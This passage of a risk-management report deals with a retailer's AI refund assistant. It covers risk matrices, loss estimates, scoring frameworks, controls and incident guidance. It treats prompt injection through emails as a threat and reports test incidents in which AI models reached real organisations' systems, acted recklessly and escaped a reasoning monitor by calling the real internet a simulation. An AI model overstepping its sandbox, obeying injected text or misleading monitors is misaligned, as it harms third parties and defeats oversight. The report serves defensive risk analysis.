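The mistake comes from the bands, which separate likelihoods of 9% and 11% but group losses of $110,000 and $900,000 together. Multiplying the scores makes it worse, because an impact score of 4 is twice a score of 2 but represents losses about a hundred times as large. The risk priority numbers in failure mode and effects analysis have the same weakness.

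*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analysed such faults mathematically and found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. They can also give the same rating to very different risks. In the retailer's matrix, for example, the cell containing A covers expected losses from $1,000 to $100,000. Cox also showed that when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. This matters for the refund assistant, which could lose small sums every week and a very large one once in twenty years.

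Despite Cox's criticism of the matrix's mathematics, a company with no data may still find a matrix useful for separating trivial risks from serious ones. Adding more bands would reduce the errors but not remove them. If the team has already estimated a likelihood of 9% and an impact of $900,000, it gains nothing by replacing them with scores of 2 and 4. It can keep the estimates in the register and use colours only to help people navigate it.

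### T1 in money

The risk team can estimate T1's yearly loss by separating ordinary use from a mass campaign, in which someone sends the assistant thousands of fraudulent emails in a short time. All the inputs are invented:

| | Ordinary use | Mass campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | Certain | 5% |
| Attempts | 500 | 20,000 |
| Share that succeed | 4% | 4% |
| Wrongful refunds | 20 | 800 |
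| Average refund | $180 | $180 |
| Loss if it happens | $3,600 | $144,000 |
| **Expected yearly loss** | **$3,600** | **$7,200** |

The total is $10,800 a year, and two-thirds of it comes from an event that the retailer would expect once in twenty years. A team that looked only at last year's losses would probably see about $3,600 and miss the rest. The total is far below the earlier crude estimate of $8,000 a month because that estimate covered every kind of wrongful refund, including false claims by customers.

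The average can mislead executives too, because no year would match it. In 19 years out of 20 the retailer would lose about $3,600, and in the other, when a campaign took place, about $147,600. The chance of at least one campaign in five years is about 23%. The average of $10,800 a year is $900 a month, well within the retailer's limit of $5,000. But if a campaign took place within one month, the loss would exceed both that limit and the $100,000 a month beyond which the retailer could not pay its suppliers.

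The entry therefore needs the size and chance of the bad case as well as the average. A loss exceedance curve, which IR 8286 illustrates alongside a matrix, plots the chance that a year's losses will exceed each amount. For T1, the chance of losing more than $1,000 is close to 100%, and the chance of losing more than $100,000 is 5%.

The matrix ranks the two parts of T1 in the wrong order, and the same estimates produce different scores depending on how the team enters them. On separate lines, ordinary use scores 5 × 2 = 10 and the campaign scores 2 × 4 = 8, although the campaign contributes twice as much to the expected loss. If the team instead enters T1 on a single line, as a certain loss of $10,800 a year, it scores 5 × 3 = 15.

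### How much the total depends on the inputs

To see which guesses matter most, the team can change one input at a time and leave the others as they were:

| Input | First estimate | Range tried | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attempts in a year | 500 | 250 to 1,000 | $9,000 to $14,400 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 4% | 1% to 10% | $2,700 to $27,000 |
| Yearly chance of a campaign | 5% | 1% to 20% | $5,040 to $32,400 |
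| Attempts in a campaign | 20,000 | 5,000 to 40,000 | $5,400 to $18,000 |
| All four together | | All low to all high | $540 to $162,000 |

The highest total is 300 times the lowest. The four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so a simulation that drew each one at random would usually give a narrower range. Even so, reporting only $10,800 would imply far more precision than the team has.

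The table also shows where more work would help. Doubling the number of ordinary attempts adds only $3,600, so the team needn't spend weeks counting them. The success rate matters much more, and the engineers can test it. If they sent the assistant 500 realistic hostile emails and 20 succeeded, they could be 95% confident that the success rate for such emails was between about 2.5% and 6%. With the other inputs unchanged, that would narrow the expected loss to between about $7,000 and $16,000 a year.

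No test can measure the chance of a campaign in the same way. The assistant is new, and the retailer may have no record of anything similar, so it has to ask people who know about fraud.

### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Expert elicitation is a structured way of getting numbers from experts' judgement. The organiser first defines the event so precisely that everyone could later agree whether it had happened. For example, "more than 5,000 emails in one month that try to make the assistant pay a refund" would work, whereas "a serious attack on the assistant" is too vague.

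The experts then answer separately in writing, because in a meeting people tend to follow the most senior or confident speaker. They compare their reasons, then privately revise their answers. The organiser combines the final answers and keeps the individual ones on record.

Suppose a fraud investigator puts the yearly chance of a campaign at 10%, a security engineer at 4% and the head of customer service at 1%. Their average is the 5% used in the calculation. If the organiser used the geometric mean, which gives less weight to the highest answer, the result would be 3.4% and T1's expected loss would fall from $10,800 to about $8,500. Both methods are defensible, so the choice should be recorded. The disagreement is also informative, because the investigator may know of a gang that has already attacked another shop.

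For a quantity such as the number of ordinary attempts, the organiser can ask for a low, a most likely and a high value. A common formula counts the most likely value four times. With answers of 200, 400 and 1,200, it gives:

(200 + 4 × 400 + 1,200) ÷ 6 = 500

The high answer raises the estimate above the most likely value, which makes sense when fraud could grow a lot but can't fall below zero.

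People often give ranges that are too narrow. An organiser can check this by asking each expert for 90% ranges on 20 questions with known answers. About 18 of the ranges should contain the right answer. If only 10 do, the expert is overconfident, and the organiser can give them feedback or give their estimates less weight. NIST's draft of IR 8286A, a companion report on estimating risks, recommended estimates with three values. *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk*, the FAIR Institute's comments on that draft, supported this but asked for more on calibration, meaning how well people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. The institute promotes its own method of expressing cyber risk in money, but the criticism is fair, because asking for three values doesn't correct an expert's overconfidence.

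Quinn and colleagues also warn about groupthink, following trends and availability bias, which is the tendency to focus on threats that come easily to mind. An expert who read about a refund scam that morning may give a much higher estimate than they would have a week earlier. Elicitation can make such influences easier to spot, but it cannot supply knowledge that none of the experts has. A language model is not a proven substitute for the experts either, as Murray and colleagues' work with simulated experts showed.

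### CORTEX

Some researchers have proposed scoring schemes made for AI. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, sorted incidents from the AI Incident Database into 29 groups of failures. They score each group's likelihood and impact from 0 to 5, with likelihood based mainly on how many incidents the database contains. They then put the two scores into a formula:

U = 1 − e^(−3 × likelihood × impact ÷ 25)

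U makes up 35% of the final score, which runs from 0 to 1. The rest comes from five ratings of the system and its surroundings: the sensitivity of its use (15%), the level of governance (15%), technical exposure (10%), public exposure (10%) and the risk that remains after safeguards (15%).

For a general-purpose public chatbot, those five ratings contribute 0.4375 to every score. Prompt injection has a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 4, so U is 0.909 and the final score is 0.756, which counts as "high". But two groups with a likelihood of zero still score 0.438. No failure of this chatbot can rate as "critical", because even one with the highest possible likelihood and impact scores 0.770, below the required 0.85.

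The formula's curve also flattens as risk increases, although Muhammad and colleagues want it to amplify the most serious combinations. Raising the product of likelihood and impact from 0 to 5 adds 0.451 to U, whereas raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.041. The governance rating is also strange because it rises when a system faces stricter oversight or its owner has audited processes, so a retailer could improve its management of AI and receive a higher risk score.

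They tested the scheme on ten of the groups by changing the inputs slightly at random, 1,000 times for each group. The scores barely moved. For prompt injection, 90% of the results were at or below 0.771. Small input changes should barely move a weighted average, so this stability is not evidence that the scores predict losses. Parts of the commentary also contradict the formula. In one case, a lower rating for remaining risk is said to have raised the final score, but under the formula it would reduce the score.

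The data behind the likelihoods also have problems. The paper describes mapping more than 1,200 incidents, but the counts in its table add up to 624. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that incident databases are affected by underreporting and bias, and that their own impact scores depend heavily on expert judgement. The 29 groups could still be useful as a checklist, but the scores are a poor basis for ranking the refund assistant against a warehouse fire, because a score of 0.756 is not in a unit that applies to both risks.

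### The rule-based method

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) proposes a way to make ratings repeatable. An assessor examines a system's files and scores each security control from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). Fixed rules then combine these scores into a feasibility level, also from 0 to 3, for each attack technique in MITRE ATLAS. A technique's feasibility is 3 if any core defence against it is missing, however strong the other defences are. The system's owner rates impact separately.

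The rule about core defences is sensible because, unlike an average, it doesn't let good record-keeping hide a missing check on refunds. Each rating also includes a record of the files that led to it, so a reviewer can see why it changed.

In one of several tests of the method, a computer checked 302 logical conditions, such as that every possible set of scores produces a rating and that strengthening a control never makes an attack look easier. All 302 held. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent, but they could still be wrong about which attacks would work.

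They also applied the method to five open-source AI projects, scoring only 15 of the 62 controls because evidence for the others is seldom public. When they assumed that up to eight of those controls were at full strength, a summary of the ratings fell by 7% to 18%, but every project still had at least one technique at the highest feasibility. They then made real changes in two projects, adding a list of software components and an automatic security scan. In each, only one of 54 techniques moved to a lower level.

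The ratings depend on which controls are treated as essential and how assessors score them. When Huang and colleagues treated every relevant control as essential, all 54 techniques in all five projects got the highest feasibility rating, both before and after the improvements. Two assessors who scored the same 15 controls in two projects agreed exactly in 60% of cases and were within one level in 97%. A one-level difference can still matter, although Huang and colleagues present the 97% figure as reassuring. If one assessor gives an essential control a 1 and the other gives it a 0, that alone can move a technique to the highest feasibility rating.

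Huang and colleagues state that their levels are not likelihoods and don't account for how often attackers try or how they adapt. The retailer could use the method to track whether its defences improve from one version of the assistant to the next. It would still need the monetary calculation to compare T1 with other business risks. Neither this method nor CORTEX has evidence from actual attacks or losses that a higher score means more harm.

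### When several entries share one fault

Registers list risks on separate lines, which makes the risks look independent. Suppose the retailer uses the supplier's model in two other systems, one that checks invoices and one that issues vouchers. For each of the three systems, the register lists a 5% yearly chance that the model will follow instructions in a stranger's text and cause a $60,000 loss.

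The expected loss for all three is $9,000 a year, and adding the three averages is correct even if the risks are linked, provided that no loss appears twice. The error is to assume that the bad years will also be spread out:

| | Three unrelated faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Chance of losing more than $100,000 in a year | 0.7% | 5% |
| Chance that all three fail in the same year | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 20 |

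If the three systems share a fault, one update to the supplier's model could make them all fail in the same week and cost $180,000. Executives reading three separate $60,000 entries would see losses that the retailer could survive individually.

Quinn and colleagues recommend considering combinations of risks. A register with separate entries for a website failure and a help desk failure may need a third for both at once. They also recommend looking for cascades, in which one event triggers the next. The retailer could add an entry for "a fault in the supplier's model affects every system that uses it" and link the three others to it. It should then avoid counting the $60,000 losses twice in the total. Matrix scores can't be added to get a combined rating, so three risks scored 8 don't make a risk of 24.

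### Attackers who respond to success

Fraudsters can see what works, so the number of attempts may rise with the success rate. The calculation for T1 doesn't account for this because it holds attempts at 500 a year. Suppose a new version of the model raises the success rate from 4% to 8%. If the number of attempts stays the same, the ordinary loss doubles to $7,200. If people share the trick online and attempts rise to 2,000, the loss reaches $28,800.

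A more serious problem with the campaign estimate is that it assumes 4% of the emails would succeed, as in ordinary use. But a fraudster is most likely to send 20,000 emails after finding wording that works. With a success rate of 40%, the campaign would cause 8,000 wrongful refunds and cost $1.44 million. If the yearly chance of such a campaign is 5%, T1's expected loss would be $75,600, seven times the first estimate. Changing one input at a time did not reveal this, because the success rate and the size of the attack would rise together.

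The estimate can also be too high, since fraudsters may lose interest if another shop is easier to cheat. ONR's refusal to use numerical estimates for security decisions makes sense for a nuclear regulator, but a retailer that did the same would have no figure to compare with its other risks. The retailer can keep the number if it records how it assumes attackers will behave, calculates at least one case in which they have found a reliable method, and updates the estimate when the model changes or attempts suddenly increase.

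### Harm to people

The retailer has separate limits for money and for harm to people, so its register must also keep the two separate. If a stranger obtains a customer's address through T3 once every two years, and each incident costs the retailer $50, the expected loss is $25 a year, and a ranking by money would put T3 last. But at that rate T3 would affect five people in ten years, and the retailer's limit for such serious harm is less than one.

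The reputational terms in NIST's draft would only partly correct this. Reputation suffers when people hear about a harm, and a customer may never learn that the assistant revealed her address. IR 8286 is a better basis because it lets analysts express consequences in human as well as financial terms.

Putting a money value on harm is still useful for some decisions. A company that has to judge whether the cost of a safeguard is grossly disproportionate needs some way to compare the two. The mistake is to record only the converted figure, because readers can't then tell whether $50,000 means an injured customer or a broken delivery van. The retailer can avoid this by giving money and people separate rows and comparing each with its own limit:

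| | T1: refund triggered by text in an email | T3: stranger obtains a customer's details |
|---|---|---|
| How often | About 20 successes in an ordinary year, and a 5% yearly chance of a campaign with 800 or more | About once every two years |
| Money | $10,800 a year on average; $144,000 in a campaign, or $1.44 million if the attacker has found reliable wording | $25 a year on average |
| People harmed | None directly | Five in ten years |
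| Compared with the limits | Within $5,000 in an ordinary month, far above it in a campaign | At least five times the limit for serious harm |
| Shared causes | The supplier's model, which other systems also use | The retailer's identity check |
| Weakest number | The chance of a campaign | The number of cases, since victims may never find out |
| Owner | Head of customer service | Head of customer service |
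| Status | Awaiting the owner's decision | Awaiting the owner's decision |

The executives can compare T1's figures directly with those for a warehouse fire. They can't do this for T3, but they can see that T3 is already over its limit, while T1 would exceed its limit only in a bad year. On these numbers, T3 should come first, although it costs the retailer less than almost anything else in the register.

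## Choosing controls and keeping the records current

The head of customer service has to decide what to do about T1 (a refund triggered by text in an email) and T3 (a stranger obtaining a customer's details). Some of the seven treatment options in ISO 31000 would help only the retailer.

### Treatments that reduce harm

Suppose an insurer offers to pay any loss above $20,000 from a fraud campaign, for a premium of $9,000 a year. With a 5% yearly chance of a $144,000 campaign, the retailer would get back $6,200 a year on average. It might still buy the policy, because it could survive losing $20,000 in a month but not $100,000. Buying the policy counts as risk treatment under ISO 31000, but it wouldn't reduce the amount the fraudsters take.

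For T3, insurance would do even less:

| Option in ISO 31000 | T1: money lost | T3: harm to the person whose details leak |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid: staff answer all email | No refunds through the assistant, though clerks make mistakes too | A stranger would have to fool a clerk |
| Take more risk: raise the $200 limit | Higher losses | No change |
| Remove the source: keep addresses out of the model's reach | No change | The assistant can't reveal an address |
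| Change the likelihood: send a code to the customer's registered email address before discussing an order | Little change | Posing as the customer becomes harder |
| Change the consequences: stop automatic refunds after a surge | Smaller losses in a campaign | No change |
| Share: buy insurance | The insurer bears most of a large loss | No change |
| Retain: accept the risk | No change | No change |

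Safety standards count only measures that make harm less likely or less severe, which Guide 51 calls risk reduction. This excludes insurance, which changes who pays after the harm, and acceptance, which changes only the record. No system is free of risk, so someone still has to accept what remains after the reduction. In T3, the retailer would also be accepting a risk on behalf of customers who have no say.

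The owner should therefore reject insurance and acceptance as answers to T3. To meet the retailer's limit, the rate for T3 has to fall from five people in ten years to fewer than one. Keeping addresses out of the model's reach and sending a code would both help, and the first is easier to verify.

### The control list and the statement of applicability

The controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 cover policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. Annex B gives guidance on implementing them. Dhiman notes that Annex C lists sources of risk such as model drift, a gradual change in how well a model performs.

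The organisation first works out which controls its chosen treatments need. It then compares them with Annex A to check that it hasn't overlooked any, and adds its own where the annex has nothing suitable. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives the reason for each inclusion and exclusion. Management also has to approve a treatment plan and accept the residual risks.

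Part of the retailer's statement might look like this:

| Control | Included? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of concerns (A.3.3) | Yes | Staff may notice misleading summaries (T6) |
| Operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6) | Yes | Refunds can surge (T1) or fail to arrive (H1) |
| Event logs (A.6.2.8) | Yes | The retailer must be able to reconstruct disputed claims (T2) |
| Data provenance (A.7.5) | No | The retailer trains no model, and its scope excludes the supplier's training data |
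| Suppliers (A.10.3) | Yes | Someone could tamper with the supplier's model (T4) |
| Automatic stop after a surge in refunds (the retailer's own) | Yes | T1 |

The comparison with Annex A works best as a final check, because a company that starts from the annex can mark all 38 controls "yes" and produce a tidy statement without thinking about its own system.

Most of the list is organisational. Two retailers could both include "operation and monitoring" when one runs a program that halts refunds within seconds and the other holds a monthly meeting about the assistant. The meeting would do little against 20,000 emails sent overnight. Each "yes" for a technical risk therefore needs to refer to something an engineer can test.

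NIST's control overlays are one possible source of technical controls. An overlay selects and adapts controls for a particular kind of system from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. According to Claw Times, an AI news site, NIST was developing overlays for single AI agents and for groups of agents in April 2026, with no firm publication date. The single-agent overlay would suit the refund assistant, but the retailer doesn't have to wait for it. SP 800-53 already contains basic controls such as least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs.

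### One traceable row for T1

For T1, the engineers propose a limit in the retailer's own program. The program stops automatic refunds when the day's total is 100 above the usual number. Staff then handle all claims until the owner has found the cause.

At $180 a refund, 100 extra refunds cost $18,000, so that is the most a sudden campaign could take. The ordinary losses of $3,600 a year stay the same:

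expected yearly loss = $3,600 + 5% × $18,000 = $4,500

Without the limit, it was $10,800. The retailer also needs a matching clause for the record. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, can help because it links technical measures for AI agents to outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. It pairs least privilege with outcome PR.AA-05, and mechanisms that block or end an agent's activity with RS.MI-01.

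| Field | Entry for T1 |
|---|---|
| Threat | Text in an email makes the assistant pay a refund it should not |
| Technical control | The program stops automatic refunds when the day's total is 100 above the usual number |
| Matching clauses | ISO/IEC 42001, A.6.2.6; Cybersecurity Framework, RS.MI-01 |
| Owner | Head of customer service, who can switch off automatic refunds |
| Test | Engineers replace the model with a stand-in that requests a refund for every email, and check that payments stop |
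| Evidence | Date, program version and result of the last test |
| Risk before the control | $10,800 a year on average; $144,000 in a campaign |
| Residual risk | $4,500 a year on average; $18,000 in a campaign |
| Not covered | Slow campaigns |

Dhiman calls the links in a scheme like this a "traceability spine". A reader can start anywhere in the row. An auditor who has the clause can find the test, and an engineer who wants to remove the limit can find which threat it addresses and whom to ask.

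The limit is useful partly because it doesn't depend on the model. Even if an attacker found wording that worked 40% of the time, a campaign would cost $18,000, compared with $1.44 million without the limit. The limit also reduces the retailer's uncertainty. With all four of the risk team's inputs at their highest values, the expected loss would be $21,600 a year instead of $162,000.

The residual risk is still too high for the retailer's own criteria. In a month with a campaign, T1 alone would cost about $18,300, and the limit is $5,000. To stay within that limit, the program would have to stop after 26 extra refunds. If the retailer normally pays 130 refunds a day, chance variation alone would trigger that stop about five days a year, and honest customers would wait while staff caught up. The managers who set the $5,000 limit, rather than the head of customer service alone, need to decide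 whether they would prefer these false alarms or a 5% yearly chance of exceeding the limit.

A patient attacker could also get 27 refunds a day for a month without triggering the limit, and collect about $146,000. A second limit on the monthly total would catch this, but only after a larger loss, because the monthly total varies more and needs a higher trigger. Until the retailer adds one, it should label the $4,500 in the row as the residual risk from ordinary use and sudden campaigns only.

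### Threats without controls and controls without threats

When every control has a row, the retailer can compare the controls with its twelve threats and hazards:

| Control | Reduces | May make worse |
|---|---|---|
| $200 limit on each refund | T1, T2, H2 | None found |
| Automatic stop after a surge | T1, T2 | H1 |
| Filter for hostile instructions | T1, T6 | H1 |
| Code sent before discussing an order | T3 | H1, H5 |
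| Fixed wording for product safety | H3 | None found |
| Block on email from abroad | None found | H1, H5 |

Six of the twelve don't appear in the middle column: T4 (tampering), T5 (floods of email), H1 (valid claims refused or unpaid), H4 (private details in a reply), H5 (unequal treatment) and H6 (promises the policy doesn't allow). The owner has to choose a treatment for each or record a decision to accept it. H1 is the most worrying because no control reduces it and four could make it worse. Someone who reviewed the controls one at a time would probably miss this.

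The block on foreign email has no threat listed beside it. The law or a contract might require it, or it might address a threat that someone forgot to record, so the retailer should ask before removing it. If nobody can give a reason, the block only harms honest customers who are travelling.

A filled cell is weak evidence that a risk is under control. T3 has a control in this table, but nobody has shown that it brings the number of cases below the limit. The retailer should look for blanks first, then ask how much the control in each filled cell reduces the risk and who has measured the reduction.

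### Events that should reopen the threat model

A threat model describes a system on a particular date. Some changes can make it wrong overnight:

| Event | What may no longer be true | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | How often the model obeys text in an email, and how often it refuses valid claims | Repeat the tests with hostile emails and recheck a sample of refusals |
| A new tool or permission | The diagram, and the most an attacker could gain | Redraw the diagram and ask the STRIDE questions about each new connection |
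| A new supplier | Who sees the data, who pays for failures and what notice the retailer gets | Review the scope, the contract, T4 and T5 |
| An incident or near-miss | That the path was closed, or that the control worked | Trace what happened, correct the estimates and look for the same fault elsewhere |

For example, if the retailer lets the assistant change delivery addresses, a stranger could redirect a $900 television without requesting a refund. The $200 limit and the automatic stop would not prevent this.

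NIST, NSA and CISA define a near-miss as an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. One example is a clerk happening to spot a manipulated summary before approving a refund. The retailer loses no money, so the near-miss won't appear in its accounts, and the risk team will hear about it only if the clerk has a quick way to report it.

The retailer may not hear about a new model version either, so it could send the same 500 hostile emails to a test copy of the assistant every month. A rise from 20 successful attacks to 40 would be strong evidence that something had changed, but the test would miss small changes because a rise from 20 to 25 could easily be chance.

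The simplest way to connect these events to the records is to add a question to the change form that engineers and buyers already use, and to hold back the release until the risk owner answers it. A yearly review can catch changes that the form misses. A revised standard usually takes less work. If ISO renumbers a clause, for example, the retailer can correct the clause number in each row without changing the threat model.

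Saul (2026), who runs a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends preparing four records before an incident: the accounts and keys an AI system uses, its data flows, the ways it can fail, and a decision tree for containing it. The decision tree should cover what staff can isolate without halting the business, and the consequences of doing nothing. For the refund assistant, it might include a step where the night manager stops refunds but lets the assistant keep answering questions about deliveries.

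### The 2026 testing incidents

Records can also be wrong from the start. In 2026, while the AI developer Anthropic was testing its models' hacking ability, the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three incidents, and its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth in September. All four took place in test environments built by the same outside partner.

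These environments were assumed to have no internet connection, and Anthropic's instructions to the models stated this as fact. But Anthropic and the partner had misunderstood each other, and a misconfiguration left the connection open without either company knowing. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the problem.

Anthropic wanted to measure what the models could do, so it ran them without their usual safeguards against hacking. This was safe only if the environment was sealed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the first report, Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

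The models' behaviour also contributed. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It still believed that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

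Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 test runs but missed some others that also had internet access. It found the fourth incident among the missed runs in August, while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

Anthropic then changed how it runs these tests, and asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to do the same. Testers must now verify the isolation before every evaluation and monitor the model while it works, so they can end a run that leaves its scope. They must also confirm that each task can be solved within its scope, since a model facing an impossible task may look for a solution outside it. Instructions must state limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather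 than as claims about the environment.

One unchecked assumption can affect several companies. *Rogue Agents*, a blog post by the security vendor Evoke Security, reports that the same misconfiguration also affected tests of a Meta model. Checks can also miss flaws. OpenAI reported in July that its models had escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw, so they could have escaped even if an earlier check had found the environment sealed.

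The refund assistant's records contain similar assumptions. The scope statement reads, "The supplier must tell us before it changes the model", but this is only what the contract requires. The retailer can turn each assumption into a check:

| Assumption | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The supplier announces changes to the model | Compare its notices with the results of the monthly test emails |
| Refunds can go only to the original card | Try to send one to a new card from a test account |
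| The model can't see other customers' addresses | Read the exact text that the program sends to the model |
| Automatic refunds stop after a surge | Run the test in the T1 row |

Each check needs a person's name and a date. The retailer should start with any assumption that led it to leave out another safeguard. For example, if it decided not to check identities before refunds because "the money can only go back to the original card", it should test that claim before the others.

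### How much is known about whether AI controls work

There is little evidence for controls that depend on a model's judgement. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, for example, tested their method of cleaning incoming text on one small chatbot, using a fixed set of prompts.

Anthropic also tested whether its own monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Its new live monitors detected the behaviour reliably. The classifiers that block dangerous actions by its coding agent would have stopped two of the three. A monitor that examines the model's written reasoning after the event missed the most serious incident, because the model had described the real internet as a simulation in that reasoning.

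These results are useful, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the failures. But they cover only three incidents, and the company tested its own products, some of which it had built in response to them. A monitor that would have caught last summer's incidents may miss future ones. Neither study measured whether organisations that use the controls lose less money or harm fewer people.

The retailer's own tests will leave uncertainty too. If 300 hostile emails all fail, the retailer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such emails would succeed. At 1%, a campaign of 20,000 emails would still produce 200 wrongful refunds, and a real attacker would try wording the tests didn't cover. If the retailer combines two filters that each stop 90% of attacks, together they will stop 99% only if they fail independently, which is unlikely if both rely on the same model.

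Engineers can check a limit in ordinary code by reading the code and confirming that it stops paying refunds at the right number, whatever an email contains. It therefore makes sense to use filters to reduce the number of attacks that get through, and ordinary code to cap the damage from the rest. A cap works for refunds, which a program can count, but not for unsafe advice about heaters, where the harm is in the wording of a reply.

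### The ten incident practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving AI agents, which they call "super intelligence" (SI) agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes them as the US government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments in which companies test AI models. The examples in the last column are for the refund assistant:

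| Stage | Practice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Let the assistant see only the order it is dealing with |
| | 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff | Rehearse a day without the assistant |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Send an alert when refunds surge |
| | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Check that the alert arrives and that the assistant can't switch it off |
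| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence | Save the emails, the model's requests and the refund orders |
| | 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity | Cancel the program's access to the payment service |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | Close the route and repeat the test |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Tell customers whose details leaked |
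| | 9. Notify government | Inform the data protection regulator where the law requires it |
| | 10. Share information publicly | Warn other shops about the method |

The practices deal with "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator has set. The agencies count an attacker's instructions as instructions, so T1 would not primarily be a control incident. It could be a control incident if the assistant decided by itself to pay customers more than the policy allows, since the agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions. The retailer can use the same preparations for both, but it should record them as different events because the remedies differ. For example, a filter against hostile emails would not stop the assistant from overpaying unprompted.

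Some of the advice reflects what went wrong in the summer. The agencies tell organisations to expect agents to often find and exploit misconfigurations, and to restrict network access to an approved list where possible. They also caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. That would require a real change. METR's president told Congress in October that leading developers had come to rely almost entirely on such monitoring because of the volume of data. Johnson adds that the agencies want executives to help decide when to pause or restart a project, and companies to work with independent auditors.

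It is less clear who should follow the practices. The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to those that deploy such agents. NSA (2026) strongly encourages every organisation that uses the technology to adopt all ten practices. Adopting them in full would be excessive for a retailer with one email assistant, but the parts that take little effort, such as a rehearsed shutdown and a tested alert, are worth having.

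### The criticism about victims

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), an opinion piece of 3 December, criticises the agencies' guidance for leaving victims dangerously exposed. But practice 8 covers coordination with affected parties, and the preparations under practice 2 include a channel for third parties to report incidents.

The criticism still has merit because the ten practices are voluntary and are meant for the organisation that runs the agent. A victim also can't use a reporting channel until it knows about the incident. The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July dated from April, and the company notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything and depended on Anthropic to check its own records and tell them.

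Responsibilities for handling AI incidents are also unsettled. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the resulting future work, which includes updating its general guidelines on incident response and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. These roles may not cover an organisation whose systems are entered by someone else's agent.

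In a checklist, SANS, a security training organisation, asks whether a company's response plan covers whom to call, what to request and what it owes its customers if a vendor's internal test breaches its systems. The retailer's plan probably does not. An agent under test at another company could enter the retailer's order database without emailing the assistant, so none of T1 to T6 covers the event. It is also outside the assistant's scope, and belongs in the company-wide register under the head of IT. The entry should include a public address for incident reports and a list of what to request from the other company: the dates, the records its agent opened, and proof that it has deleted any copies.

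## Whether management standards reduce harm in older fields

ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, so no company can have held a certificate for much longer than two years. Workplace safety and information security have had certifiable standards since around 2000, which has given researchers time to compare organisations with and without certificates.

Most of the useful evidence concerns OHSAS 18001, a workplace-safety standard that the British Standards Institution published in 1999. It required a company to identify hazards, assess risks, set up controls and measure the results, much as the AI standards do. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it set no required level of performance, so a company with many accidents could still be certified. According to OSHwiki, OHSAS 18001 ended in 2021, after companies had moved to its successor, ISO 45001.

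### The US study of OHSAS 18001

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combines certification records for 1995 to 2016 with workplace-level injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022), an interview with the chair of the ISO committee on workplace safety, gives more detail on an earlier version of the study. Ten certification companies supplied the name, address and certification date of just over 1,300 US sites. The Bureau surveys nearly 230,000 workplaces a year, and private employers are legally required to reply. The researchers could therefore follow individual sites before and after certification. BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* reports that the analysis included roughly 300 certified sites, presumably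 because many of the others had no survey data for the right years.

Safer sites were more likely to seek certification. In the earlier version, each additional injury or illness lowered a site's odds of adopting the standard within two years by 21%, and each case serious enough for time off work lowered them by 36%. Because of this selection effect, simply comparing certified and uncertified sites would overstate how much certification improves safety.

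To deal with this, the researchers first used propensity score matching. They estimated from each site's characteristics how likely it was to become certified, then paired certified sites with uncertified ones that had been about as likely. They then used a difference-in-differences comparison, which compares how much each group changed. Suppose a certified site and its match both start with 10 injuries a year. If the match falls to 9 and the certified site to 7.2, the certified site has 20% fewer injuries than the 9 it would have had if it had followed its match's trend.

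The study's estimate is also 20% for all injuries and illnesses, and 24% for cases in which the worker had to change jobs or restrict their duties. The earlier version found 19% fewer cases involving time off, but its estimate for the most severe cases was too imprecise to be much use. The study is therefore good evidence on injuries in general but weaker evidence on the most severe ones.

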